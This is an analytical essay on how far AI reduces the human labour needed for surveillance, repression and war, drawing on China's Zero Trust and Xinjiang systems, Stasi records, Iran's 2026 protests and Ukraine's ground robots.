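Chinese officials resisted the monitoring itself. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party's discipline inspectors developed an anti-corruption system called Zero Trust, which local governments began to abandon in 2019. Stephen Chen described the system in the *South China Morning Post* article *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off* (February 2019).

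The system used protected government databases to map officials' relationships and look for signs of corruption, such as a sudden rise in savings, a new car, or a bid for a government contract in the name of an official, a relative or a friend. It estimated the probability of corruption and alerted the authorities if it passed a set threshold. It could also use satellite images to check whether an official had taken money meant for a village road. Discipline inspectors had spent many hours labelling suspicious patterns in old data to train it.

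Its developers limited the experiment to 30 counties and cities, about 1% of the country's administrative area, that were relatively poor and far from the centres of power. One researcher told Chen that this was meant to avoid large-scale resistance, especially from the most powerful bureaucrats. Some officials the system had caught since 2012 went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment.

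Officials resisted the system. A discipline inspector in Xiushui county said that none of them wanted to hand over the data, although they usually did so "with a bit of pressure". Some argued that no law or regulation allowed a computer to search such sensitive databases. In Hunan province, Mayang county, Huaihua city and Li county shut the system down, while inspectors in Ningxiang kept using it but said they were under enormous pressure.

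The popular explanation is that Zero Trust worked too well. Researchers on the project said that local governments might not feel comfortable with the technology, but the governments did not answer Chen's questions. The system also had faults. It was poor at explaining why it had flagged someone, so inspectors had to check each result. Zhang Yi, the inspector in Ningxiang, added that it could not phone the person concerned. AI systems can now make phone calls and explain at length why they flagged someone, though a fluent explanation can still be wrong.

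In 2019 the researchers saw little or no hope of expanding Zero Trust nationwide, but the party has since returned to the idea. In January 2026 its discipline commission called for faster work on a "digital discipline inspection and supervision system", according to the translation in *What the CCDI Plenary Tells us about China's Anti-Corruption & Discipline Inspection*. Soon after, eight government agencies issued guidelines for using AI to look for corruption in public tenders, The Standard reported in *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*.

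Zhejiang, a rich coastal province, already had such a system. Feng Jiang, who administered state assets there, lost his job and received a prison sentence of two and a half years after software flagged tenders he had helped to rig. One was a lighting contract with 26 bidders, in which the winner scored far above the average without any obvious advantage. Xiong reports in *The Sword That Cuts Inward* that systems across the province have produced 198,000 serious alerts, of which 73% proved correct. Xiong admires the programme, so these figures call for some caution. Even if they are right, they don't show that software could find disloyal officials equally well, because disloyalty may not leave documents and payments behind as a rigged tender does.

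The officials who resisted Zero Trust therefore seem to have gained time rather than a lasting victory. They kept the system out of most of the country for years but could not stop the party from building others. Local governments will find it harder to reject a policy from the national leadership than it was to get rid of an experiment that only a few of them had joined.

Their resistance may still have affected the later systems and the rules for using them. The communiqué of January 2026 requires inspectors to use the digital system strictly according to rules and laws, which at least addresses the old objection that no law authorised it. The tender systems also concentrate on public contracts, while Zero Trust was used to examine officials' private lives. That limit may not last, because Liu Yi, an academic quoted in *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* (Yang, 2026), wants new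 platforms to analyse family ties as well as money flows.

The Hunan officials were probably protecting themselves more than the public, so their success may not have been good for anyone else. But the same tools could threaten officials who resist for better reasons. The commission building the digital system also has orders to remove "two-faced people", whose words and actions don't match. The communiqué doesn't connect the two tasks, but records that reveal an official's meetings with contractors could also reveal that the official warned a dissident.

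## How many people surveillance and repression need, from the Stasi to China and Iran

Watching a whole population takes far more people than watching its officials. Some of the best records come from East Germany, whose secret police, the Ministry for State Security or Stasi, left most of its files behind when the state collapsed. Gieseke's *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit* reports that the Stasi had about 91,000 full-time staff at the end. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports a historian's estimate that it also had about 189,000 informers in 1989, more than the earlier figure of 174,000.

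### What the Stasi's people did

The Stasi had 5.7 full-time staff and 11.8 informers for every thousand of East Germany's 16 million inhabitants. *The Stasi* finds that about one in fifty adults worked for the agency in any given year of the 1970s and 1980s. By a commonly quoted estimate, the Soviet Union had one secret police officer for every 5,830 people at the height of Stalin's terror, while East Germany had one for every 176. The Stasi of the 1980s mostly tried to find out what people were planning and quietly disrupt it, which seems to take far more staff than shooting hundreds of thousands of people, as Stalin's police did.

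The Stasi's staff more than doubled between 1968 and 1982, partly because better relations with the West brought in diplomats, journalists and visitors whom it wanted to watch. At headquarters, the phone-tapping department grew by 271% and the personnel department by 406%. The Stasi demanded political reliability from everyone, even its kitchen staff, so a larger workforce meant more people to vet.

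Much of the work was tedious. Stasi staff in postal uniforms sat in hidden rooms at 15 sorting offices and filtered all letters against set criteria. They looked more closely at foreign mail and at letters to and from East Berlin and the regional capitals, according to the Stasi-Mediathek. By the late 1980s the Stasi could tap at most 4,000 calls at once but had far too few people to analyse them, Arno Polzin notes in *Staatssicherheit* (2015), edited by Daniela Münkel. About 2,900 other staff intercepted radio signals and cross-border calls.

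The Stasi's work led to few trials. In 1988 its investigations brought 2,572 people to court, or one for every 35 full-time staff. Most of the defendants had tried to leave the country or had kept applying to leave. The Stasi often avoided arresting political opponents in those years because arrests damaged East Germany's reputation abroad. Instead it used *Zersetzung* ("decomposition"), its term for secretly ruining people's reputations and arranging for them to fail at work. This took a great deal of planning, and often the help of people around the victim.

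### How much of the Stasi's work AI could do

Nobody recorded how the 91,000 Stasi employees divided their hours, so any estimate depends on assumptions. The table gives one possible division and a guess at how much of each kind of work AI could do in late 2026.

| Work | Assumed share of staff hours | Part AI could do | Share of all hours AI could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening mail, tapping phones, intercepting radio | 7% | 90% | 6% |
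| Reading reports, writing and searching files | 25% | 80% | 20% |
| Running informers, interrogation, *Zersetzung* | 25% | 20% | 5% |
| Following, searching, arresting, guarding, border checks | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Personnel, training, transport, upkeep | 13% | 30% | 4% |
| Total | 100% | | 38% |

The 7% in the first row covers the 2,900 interception staff and an assumed 3,000 or so who monitored domestic phones and mail. AI cannot open paper mail, but most letters are now electronic messages, which software can read directly. The fourth row is large because the Stasi's 91,000 staff included bodyguards, passport officers and a guard regiment of about 11,000 soldiers.

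On these assumptions, AI could do the work of about 35,000 of the 91,000 staff. The result depends mostly on how much time staff spent on files. If files took only 10% of the hours and physical work took 45%, AI could do 28% of the work. If files took 40% and physical work 15%, it could do 49%. These are estimates of what AI could do, and no secret police force is known to have cut its staff on this scale.

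A government would probably use AI to increase surveillance rather than to do the same amount with fewer people. If each of 16 million people spent ten minutes a day on the phone to another of them, listening to all 1.3 million hours of conversation would take about 167,000 people working eight-hour shifts. The Stasi could never have done this, but software can now transcribe the calls and pick out the ones that might interest the police.

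Intelligence services already seem to use language models. In September 2026 the American company Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted a suspected Chinese intelligence operation that misused its Claude models, according to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026). The case does not show whether using Claude reduced the number of analysts the operation needed.

Informers are harder to replace than listeners, because many gave the Stasi access it could not get otherwise. Wolfgang Schnur, a lawyer who defended dissidents, was a leading candidate in East Germany's first free parliamentary election in March 1990. Gieseke recounts that five days before the vote, West Germany's chancellor learned that Schnur had been a Stasi informer for years. A phone in the room can now record what clients tell their lawyer, but it can't influence them as a lawyer can, for example by advising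 them to call off a demonstration.

Software might be able to do this in groups that meet online. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, imagines the FBI running hundreds of AI personas that build up a posting history over months and then join the chat groups where protesters organise. This would work less well among people who know one another in person.

### Why Xinjiang hired more police as it automated

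China has tried intensive automated surveillance on a large scale in Xinjiang, a north-western region of about 25 million people, more than half of them Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities. The authorities there combine biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores, according to Carrozza and colleagues. If such a system let a government manage with fewer police, Xinjiang should have been one of the first places where this happened.

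Police hiring in Xinjiang rose steeply instead. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold, who studied police recruitment documents for *Securitizing Xinjiang* (2019), found that the region advertised roughly 100,000 security jobs in the year to summer 2017, many times more than in earlier years. That is about four jobs per thousand inhabitants advertised in one year, while the Stasi's entire staff came to 5.7 per thousand East Germans. Some of the jobs may have stayed empty, but the figure also excludes the police Xinjiang already had.

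Most of the new jobs were for assistant police, who have less training and fewer powers than regular officers. Many of them staffed thousands of small police posts on city streets. Human Rights Watch found in 2018 that the government had also mobilised more than a million officials to stay in families' homes and report on them.

There is no reliable count of cameras in Xinjiang. The consumer website Comparitech estimated in 2019 that Urumqi, the regional capital, had about 12 public cameras per thousand people, compared with 68 in London. These estimates are rough, and the sources may have missed many cameras in Xinjiang. But if they are even roughly right, Xinjiang differed from London less in its number of cameras than in how many police were ready to act on the footage.

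The software created work for these police. Xinjiang's central system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, collects data from checkpoints, phones and cameras and flags people as suspicious. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the system's phone app for its report *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). Officers received instructions through the app on whom to investigate, and they had to enter much of the data by hand.

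In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang, according to an internal bulletin in the *China Cables*, documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", meaning the internment camps, and placed 706 in criminal detention. Officers had to find and detain these people, and the camps needed guards.

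Hiring police also gave Uyghur families with a son on the force a reason to stay out of trouble, which cameras could not do. Zenz and Leibold found that relatively high pay attracted poorly educated applicants, many of them from ethnic minorities, and argued that employing them was itself a way of keeping order.

The evidence from Xinjiang suggests that when a government uses AI to find many more suspects, it needs many more people to deal with them. It does not prove that automation increases the need for police, because the government had already decided on a crackdown and would have hired many officers anyway, perhaps even more without the software. Associated Press reporters who visited in 2021 found that armoured vehicles had disappeared from the streets and that many of the cameras had gone too, so machines did not simply take over as the government scaled down its show of force.

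*Toward Resisting AI Enabled Authoritarianism* (Friend, Reid and colleagues, 2025) claims that face-recognition grids, systems that remove social media posts and predictive policing all work with no human in the loop. That is often true of removing posts, but in Xinjiang people collected much of the data, investigated the alerts and made the arrests.

Lopez and Ottinger (2026) argue in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* that only AI could realistically supply the labour to enforce a 2026 Chinese law that forbids parents from instilling ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. AI could search millions of family chats for such ideas, but people would still have to visit the parents.

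### The calibration dilemma

The number of people a government has to deal with depends partly on how often its software is wrong. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that AI will never let rulers reliably pick out future opponents from a whole population. Any system that scores people needs a threshold above which the police act. Lowering it lets the police catch opponents they would otherwise miss, but they also harass more harmless people, who may turn against the regime. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

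The problem is worst when real opponents are rare. In one of their examples, a system scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. Suppose that it is 99% accurate, in the sense that it judges 99% of threats and 99% of harmless people correctly. Then

threats caught = 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

and only about one in a thousand of the people it flags is a threat. The authorities can ignore the alerts, in which case the system is useless, or chase them all and waste their officers' time on angry, innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic.

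A very large police force might cope with one such list. East Germany had about 5,700 Stasi staff per million people. If a quarter of them had been investigators, each checking one suspect a week, they could have worked through 10,000 false alarms in seven weeks. They could not have kept up if the system had produced 10,000 more every week.

A second system that checks everyone the first one flags can also greatly reduce false alarms. If it is also 99% accurate and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, it clears 99% of the 10,000 harmless people and leaves about 100. It still catches nearly all ten threats, so about one in eleven of the people still flagged is a real threat. A third such check would leave about one false alarm. Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that some trade-off always remains, but better AI could make it much less severe.

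Independent checks are hard to get, however. An engineer who uses encrypted messages and deletes them for work reasons may look suspicious to any system that sees only phone data. If a share c of the false alarms has a cause that also misleads the second check, the number left is

10,000 × (c + (1 − c) × 0.01)

| Share of false alarms with a shared cause | False alarms left after the second check |
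|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| 10% | 1,090 |
| 50% | 5,050 |

Running a better model over the same records would therefore help less than gathering new information, for example by phoning the engineer's employer. AI agents can do some of this, and they might replace many of the investigators who would otherwise have to check the list. The claim that better AI cannot help is probably weakest on this point.

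Fear produces shared mistakes that are harder to correct, because people censor themselves and leave every system short of examples. The political scientist Eddie Yang measured this effect in censorship software in China. According to the summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), the software lost more accuracy in times of crisis, when people began to show their real views, and more data did not easily fix the problem. Yang studied censorship with older AI, so the size of the effect may not carry over to finding dissidents today, but systems that learn from the same cautious posts are still likely to miss the same discontent.

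Some threats leave no evidence for any system to detect. A careful organiser can leave the phone at home and talk to people in person. Many protesters decide to join only when they see their neighbours in the street, so they have no plan to detect a week earlier. Officials may also distort the data. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that local authorities hide trouble when their superiors want stability and exaggerate it when their superiors want vigilance. These seem better reasons to doubt prediction than the number of false alarms.

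How much a false alarm harms the ruler also depends on who is wrongly detained. Xinjiang's officials sent almost two thirds of the people flagged in that week of 2017 to camps, apparently without much concern about how many were harmless. Uyghurs make up less than 1% of China's population, and the state could function without most of their work. A government that wrongly detained 1% of its own engineers or soldiers would soon suffer from the loss of their work. If AI could do the engineers' and soldiers' jobs too, false alarms would harm the ruler less, and the calibration dilemma would become milder even if the software never improved.

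Anastasopoulos and Lian's main historical example, China's health codes, only partly fits their argument. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a green, yellow or red code on people's phones determined whether they could travel or leave home. Mistaken red codes caused resentment, and after protests in November 2022 the government abruptly dropped most of its controls. But the codes measured the risk of infection, not disloyalty, and people were tired of the lockdowns, which accurate codes would have enforced just as strictly.

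AI is better at recognising somebody the police are already looking for. In 2019, surveillance in the Moscow metro helped police identify Nikolay Glukhin, who had protested there alone. The system only has to match a face, and a false match does little harm if an officer compares the pictures. Governments can therefore use cameras quite effectively against known activists even if they can't predict who the next ones will be.

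### Watching did not stop the protests in Iran

A government that knows who its opponents are still needs people to stop them. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, in East Germany. The authorities had brought in thousands of police, soldiers and armed factory militia, but let the marchers pass. The Stasi had informers throughout the opposition, but could not tell the leadership how to disperse the crowd. In Münkel's collection, Helge Heidemeyer describes the Stasi as unable to change course without specific instructions, a weakness that showed again in 1989.

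After the 2022 protests, Iran's rulers installed street cameras with AI to detect women who broke the dress code by not covering their hair. Many women still left it uncovered. In January 2026 millions of people protested across all 31 provinces, and Iran's rulers ordered the use of force. Anastasopoulos and Lian call these protests the largest since the 1979 revolution. They write that the regime survived by using live ammunition and that it relied partly on foreign Shia militias.

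Estimates of the death toll differ by a factor of about ten. The Iranian government's figure was 3,117. HRANA, a US-based human rights news agency, had confirmed about 7,000 deaths by February and was still examining many other reports. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the toll "may have exceeded thirty thousand". The government had reasons to give a low figure and had cut off the internet, which made independent counting difficult. HRANA's count is probably also too low, because it includes only deaths the agency could confirm. The highest estimates depend largely on anonymous officials, so they are harder to check.

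Whichever of these figures is right, Iran's rulers depended on men willing to shoot into crowds. The cameras may have discouraged some people from joining the protests and may have helped police find protesters afterwards, when the authorities arrested tens of thousands, but the regime still needed gunmen. Its use of foreigners suggests it lacked enough Iranians for the task or did not fully trust them, although it may have wanted reinforcements simply because the protests were so widespread.

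### Lian's last-mile argument

Lian made a general argument from this dependence in October 2026. The last mile of a delivery, from the depot to the customer's door, is often the most expensive part. In repression, the equivalent is everything between a surveillance alert and a person's detention. AI has made the earlier stages much cheaper but not this one, and Lian expects autocrats' costs to rise in unexpected ways.

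One reason police numbers might rise is that software can produce alerts with little labour, but acting on them takes many people. If software flagged 10,000 people for arrest and each arrest took four officers three hours, the arrests alone would take 120,000 hours of police time, or 15,000 eight-hour shifts. The prisoners would then need guards, interrogators and cells. If surveillance becomes ten times cheaper and the government responds by watching ten times as many people, it may need more police than before to act on what it finds.

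The police may also become harder to keep loyal. An officer who learns that most people on the list are harmless has less reason to believe in the job, and one whose cousin is on the list may warn the cousin. If AI has replaced the analysts and informers, the officers who make the arrests are a larger share of the people who can still refuse, and they may ask for more money.

Rulers have three ways to limit this dependence, and the better they work, the weaker Lian's argument is. The most direct is to monitor the police as well. Gunitsky notes that AI can monitor officials without relying on informants, who have interests of their own. Location data and body cameras could show a commander which officers hung back from a crowd. As with civil servants, this works best against quiet refusal by individuals. It works less well if half a regiment hangs back together, because the commander then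 has to find other men to punish them.

Rulers can also use surveillance to stop protests before they start. If police find the organisers of a demonstration the night before, a few dozen officers may be able to prevent a protest that thousands could not have stopped the next day. Carrozza and colleagues agree that surveillance has made it significantly harder for Chinese dissidents to organise anonymously. But they report that incidents of public dissent in China have kept increasing, many of them over unpaid wages, land seizures and pollution. Protests like these often need no organiser for the police to arrest in advance, because workers at the same factory all know when they haven't been paid.

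Finally, rulers can punish people remotely, for instance by blocking their bank cards or travel permits. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned people's health codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest about frozen bank accounts. A few people did what would otherwise have taken police at many railway stations, though staff still had to check codes at the gates. Depositors still protested in July, and the protest ended in violence. Remote punishment can keep many people at home, but it does little against those who are already out protesting and have little left to lose.

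*The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Joshi, 2026) raises a broader objection, that AI has made repression larger in scale, faster and more efficient. It uses an index of digital repression that covers surveillance, censorship, internet shutdowns and disinformation. The average level rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, and falling costs have made the tools affordable for poorer governments. The index shows that governments use these methods more, which Lian would not dispute, but it doesn't measure how many police they need afterwards. Joshi's introduction also mentions Nepal and Bangladesh, where young protesters forced leaders from office.

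### What police robots and drones have done to crowds

If machines could do the arresting and dispersing, Lian's argument would no longer hold. Police mostly use drones to watch crowds, but a few forces have also used them to drop tear gas. Israel did this in 2018 against Palestinians protesting at the Gaza border. Police in the Indian state of Haryana did it in February 2024 to stop farmers marching on Delhi, and some of the farmers flew kites to bring the drones down. People flew these drones, and large numbers of security forces still blocked the protesters on the ground.

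Police robots on the ground have done even less. In 2023 New York's police department began testing the K5, a wheeled robot with cameras and no arms, in the Times Square subway station. Officers accompanied it on its rounds, and the department withdrew it after a few months. In late 2024 a ball-shaped robot began patrolling beside police officers in Wenzhou, in eastern China. It reportedly carried a net launcher and tear gas, but that doesn't show it could use them against a hostile crowd.

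As of December 2026, there seems to be no documented case of a police robot dispersing a crowd or arresting anyone without a person controlling it. Armies have gone further with ground robots, above all in Ukraine, but attacking a trench does not require bringing anyone back unharmed. To make an arrest, a machine would have to get through a crowd and hold on to one struggling person without crushing the people nearby. A ruler who did not care about injuries could use less capable machines, but would then be using them to kill people, as Iran's gunmen did.

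Remotely flown drones already reduce the number of people a commander needs for part of the work of controlling a crowd. Suppose that clearing a square takes 400 of a city's 500 riot police, so that 101 of them can prevent it by refusing. If 15 of 20 drone pilots could clear the square with gas, six pilots could prevent it by refusing, but the commander would need only 15 willing people. The pilots would be too far from the crowd for anyone there to plead with them or recognise them. But the gas would drift away within the hour, and the commander would then need the riot police to keep the crowd from coming back.

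## How much soldiers' work Ukraine's ground robots do

The Ukrainian army's ground robots completed 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Robots at work* (2026). November's total of 31,769 was the highest yet, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* (2026). In November 2025, robots had completed just over 2,900 missions, including combat missions, according to the ministry's *Over 9,000 frontline missions in March*.

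Growth slowed in the autumn, from 26% in August to about 10% in October and 1% in November. Mud may explain part of this, because it traps robots and drains their batteries. The figures also depend on what units choose to log. Units enter each successful mission in Delta, the army's battlefield software, and earn points to spend on equipment (Farrell 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). This gives them a reason to log successes but not failures, although specialists from Brave1, a state-backed defence technology cluster, check the entries.

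### What the robots are replacing

Ukraine is automating because it is short of infantry. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that frontline units often have only 50% to 60% of the soldiers they should have, and that in some sectors at most 12 fighters hold five to ten kilometres of front. In January the defence minister said that roughly 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and around 2 million men were evading mobilisation. Most of these men are probably trying to stay alive, not to put pressure on the government. Still, in a democracy that is defending itself, robots are partly doing work that people have refused to do.

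President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has told manufacturers to supply at least 50,000 ground robots in 2026, according to ForUA's *Україна хоче замінити третину піхоти роботами* (2026). Milwaukee Independent's *Ukraine races to field ground robots* (2026) reported that an official at Brave1 expected contracts for 25,000 in the first half of the year, twice as many as in all of 2025. Even 50,000 robots would not last long. At November's rate, they will have completed about 235,000 successful missions by the end of the year, or fewer than five each. Some will still be in storage, but Russian drones and mines destroy many of the others. A manufacturer said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five a day.

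The Third Army Corps has the most ambitious target. Its commander, Andriy Biletsky, argued in March that robots could replace up to a third of the infantry on the line of contact (Kohanets, *Ground Robots Could Replace One-Third of Troops*). By September the corps wanted to replace about a third of its frontline personnel by the end of the year. *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) reports that the armed forces as a whole have not confirmed such a target.

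Ukraine's ground robots are mostly used for transport. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that in the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a whole battalion of ground robots, about 95% of robot tasks are supply or evacuation and only 2% are combat. If the whole army had the same mix, its robots would have carried out roughly 700 combat missions in November. Few of these would have been assaults, since Ukrainian soldiers had carried out only "dozens" of robot assaults by September, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*.

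Kohanets reported in *Ukraine Third Army Corps Deploys Ground Robots to Evacuate 600 Wounded Soldiers* that the corps used robots for more than 18,000 missions in its first year, moving 4,500 tons of cargo and more than 600 wounded soldiers. That is about 250 kilograms of cargo per mission. A soldier with a rifle and body armour might carry 25 kilograms of cargo, so one robot can save ten soldiers a walk under fire. But before drones made the roads too dangerous, one driver in a pickup truck could have delivered the same load, so the robot probably saves no labour compared with the truck, though it does save lives.

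Commanders will sacrifice many robots to save one person. A Ukrainian soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days, and Bidochko writes that the Russians destroyed six robots sent to reach him. The seventh brought him back after a 64-kilometre journey. Ukraine's General Staff estimated in 2024 that systematic use of robots could cut losses in the units they support by up to 30%. That estimate came from a model, though some later accounts treat it as a measured result.

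### How armed robots have fought

In December 2024 the Khartiia Brigade attacked a Russian position north of Kharkiv using only robots and drones. Some robots reportedly carried heavy machine guns, while others drove anti-tank mines into Russian strongpoints and exploded. Large drones laid mines, watched the Russians and relayed radio signals, and smaller ones pinpointed targets for the robots, according to the US Army publication Red Diamond (2025). 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians Are Surrendering to Robots* cites a *Wall Street Journal* account that the brigade used about 50 aerial drones. The attack dislodged the Russians, but Ukrainian soldiers then had to go in to secure and hold the ground.

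Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* reports that a robot from the 3rd Assault Brigade has since held a fighting position for more than a month and shielded the infantry from repeated attacks. A robot can hold a position in this sense if its operator sees anyone approaching and fires in time, but it cannot search a cellar or rebuild a trench. Somebody also still has to supply its ammunition and charge its batteries.

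The largest known robot assault took place near Lyman, in eastern Ukraine, and news of it came out on 6 November 2026. Almost all the details come from Russian Telegram channels, whose account appears in Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. The Third Army Corps sent 28 armed robots and no infantry:

- Two carried automatic grenade launchers to keep the defenders under fire.
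- Eighteen carried two anti-tank launchers each, for use against light fortifications and vehicles.
- Eight carried explosives to detonate in the Russian trenches.

According to 24 Канал's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026), the Russians stopped the robots with aerial bombs and large numbers of first-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots steer into targets using a camera feed. The Russian channels had an interest in reporting a victory, but Ukrainian outlets have not disputed the claim. In *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, Axe (2026) wrote that the "Russian drones won this time" but thinks the next 28 robots might get through.

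If each robot had its own operator, at least 28 people took part in the attack, about as many as in an infantry platoon, but they were somewhere safer. That matters to a commander because the failed assault killed none of the attackers. Infantry who had seen a whole platoon die might have refused to try again the next week, while robot operators had much less reason to refuse.

### The people behind one robot

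Captain Oleksandr Yabchanka, whose battalion uses several types of robot, said in the summer of 2025 that each needs a crew. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's new ground drones are hitting the battlefield in ever-increasing numbers* quotes him: "So far, we haven’t reduced personnel, we’ve reduced risk." RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (April 2026) similarly concluded that remotely operated robots do not drastically reduce the number of people an army needs.

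A ground robot needs other crew members besides its operator. Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats* describes an operator in the 33rd Mechanized Brigade who steers by a grainy picture from the robot's front camera. He can see the road but not the sky, so an FPV drone may hit the robot without warning. When a robot gets stuck, soldiers walk several kilometres to free it, which exposes them to the danger the robot was supposed to spare them. A battery takes about four hours to charge, so the crew needs spare batteries and someone to look after them.

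Ukrainian brigades keep workshops of ten to twelve people inside their drone battalions, where technicians adapt the robots when they arrive, repair them later, and change their radio frequencies when the Russians find a new way to jam them. The work is harder because 280 Ukrainian companies make 550 different models, according to TWZ's *Inside the Effort to Build Ukraine's Ground Robot Arsenal*. Many robots arrive without the satellite terminals and night cameras that crews need, according to Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook*, so units fit their own.

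Nobody seems to have published a full count of the people needed to keep a robot working. The table shows the staff a unit might need to keep four robots moving day and night, with three eight-hour shifts. The size of the workshop is based on Ukrainian practice, and the other numbers are assumptions.

| Role | On duty at once | Needed for three shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Robot operators | 4 | 12 |
| Pilots of aerial drones that watch the routes | 4 | 12 |
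| Truck drivers, who also load and recover robots | 2 | 6 |
| Planners | 1 | 3 |
| Communications specialists | 1 | 3 |
| Workshop | varies | 11 |
| Total | | 47 |

On these assumptions, each moving robot needs about twelve people. A real unit may need fewer if it works without a drone to watch the road, as Sid's crew does, or shares its workshop with other drone teams. If the robots and aerial drones needed no operators or pilots, the unit would lose about half of its staff, including everyone who steers or fires, but would still need 23 people.

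24 Канал writes that machines in effect replaced about 6,000 infantrymen during an offensive near Lyman in September and October 2026. It gives no calculation for this figure, and readers would need to know how many people operated and repaired the machines to judge how much labour the corps saved.

Operators may also be easier to replace than the infantry were. Sid had been in the army for six months and had trained on the robots for several days. His commander said that driving a robot takes much less specialised training than aerial reconnaissance. If a dozen operators refused to work, a government could probably find and train another dozen within weeks. The technicians who keep satellite links working under jamming would take longer to replace.

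A government that relies on robots may suddenly need soldiers again. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, forcing Russia to use troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The exact number is doubtful, because the General Staff's separate tally is only 3,213 since 2022. But if the account is broadly right, Russia could use troops for these runs only because it still had them.

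### Why jamming pushes armies toward autonomy

A person steers nearly all of these robots by remote control. An autonomous robot chooses its own actions toward a goal that somebody has set. Bidochko reports that the head of Ark Robotics, a manufacturer, estimates that at most 1% of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. Most of the robots described as autonomous follow a route that a person has chosen and avoid simple obstacles.

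Software does more to help operators find targets. The Ukrainian company DevDroid has added a system that uses several cameras, including thermal ones, to spot people and movement at longer range, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*. The operator still decides whether to shoot. Some aerial drones do more on their own, steering themselves over the last few hundred metres after a pilot picks the target.

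Remote control depends on a link that the enemy can attack. Many early robots had a range of two to five kilometres, but supply routes now run 15 to 20 kilometres through the area that Russian drones watch. Hills and buildings block radio. A fibre-optic cable is immune to jamming, but a shell can cut it, and its length limits how far the robot can go. Starlink, the American satellite network, reaches much further but often cannot carry enough data for good video. Russia has used dedicated equipment to jam it since mid-2026.

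Suppose jamming cuts off a robot carrying ammunition halfway along its route. If it can only follow commands, it stops and an enemy drone soon finds it. If it can retrace its path, the unit gets the robot back, and if it can go on alone, the ammunition arrives. An armed robot that loses its link in front of an enemy trench is useless there unless it can choose its own targets, because nobody can tell it to fire.

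Armies therefore have a military reason to automate driving first and shooting later, whether or not commanders worry about disobedience. They can also deal with jamming without automating the robots. Ukrainian developers are building networks in which robots, relay drones and base stations pass signals to one another, so that the link survives when one route fails. If these networks work well enough, armies may keep people at the controls for longer. Institutions can also slow automation, as the US military's adoption of drones shows.

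### What a soldier at a console can still refuse

A Ukrainian Land Forces job advertisement lists "engaging the enemy" among a robot operator's duties, and an operator can still refuse to do it. Only a machine that selects a target and fires on its own removes the need for that operator. Whether fully autonomous forces would obey every order is a separate question, which matters most for a ruler's guard.

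Remote control still makes refusal less likely and less effective. Fear of death is a common reason to disobey, and an operator far from the fighting has little reason to fear it. The commander can watch the same video and may notice at once if an operator hesitates or misses on purpose, which is hard to prove against a rifleman in a wood. If the link runs through a satellite, the commander may be able to give the controls to someone else, so a refusal would only delay the shot unless most of the operators refused together.

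Distance from the target may also make people more willing to fire. In laboratory experiments in the early 1960s, the American psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly painful electric shocks. When the stranger was in another room, 65% continued to the strongest shock. When he was in the same room, 40% did, and when they had to press his hand onto a metal plate, 30% did. Distance from the experimenter had the opposite effect. When he left and gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth continued to the strongest shock.

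People in these experiments obeyed more when they were farther from the victim and closer to the person in charge. A robot operator is usually far from the target and may have a commander in the same room, so both effects would favour obedience. But the experiments were small, and some volunteers suspected the shocks were fake. Soldiers also differ from the volunteers in having training, comrades and an enemy trying to kill them.

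Evidence from real drone crews is less direct. In 2013 Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the medical records of US Air Force pilots. After adjusting for differences such as age and past deployments, they found that drone pilots had mental health diagnoses at about the same rate as pilots of crewed aircraft. Killing through a screen therefore does not seem to feel like a game, perhaps because a drone pilot may watch a target for days and see the bodies afterwards. But pilots can be distressed and still fire, and these records do not show how often anyone declined. No study seems to compare how infantry and robot operators respond to the same order.

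### From the front line to the capital

Ukraine's ground robots mostly carry supplies through areas where drones make it deadly for people to move, and a ruler in a peaceful capital has little need of that. The fourfold growth in missions since January shows that Ukraine can build, operate and repair robots in large numbers, but it is little evidence that robots could control a population.

Robots used against protesters in a city would avoid some of these difficulties. Streets are flatter than cratered ground, chargers are close by, and protesters seldom have jammers or explosive drones. The state also controls the mobile networks or can pressure the companies that run them. Remote control would therefore work better than it does in Ukraine, and a ruler would have less need for autonomy to get around jamming. The remaining reason to want autonomous robots would be that human operators might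 refuse orders.

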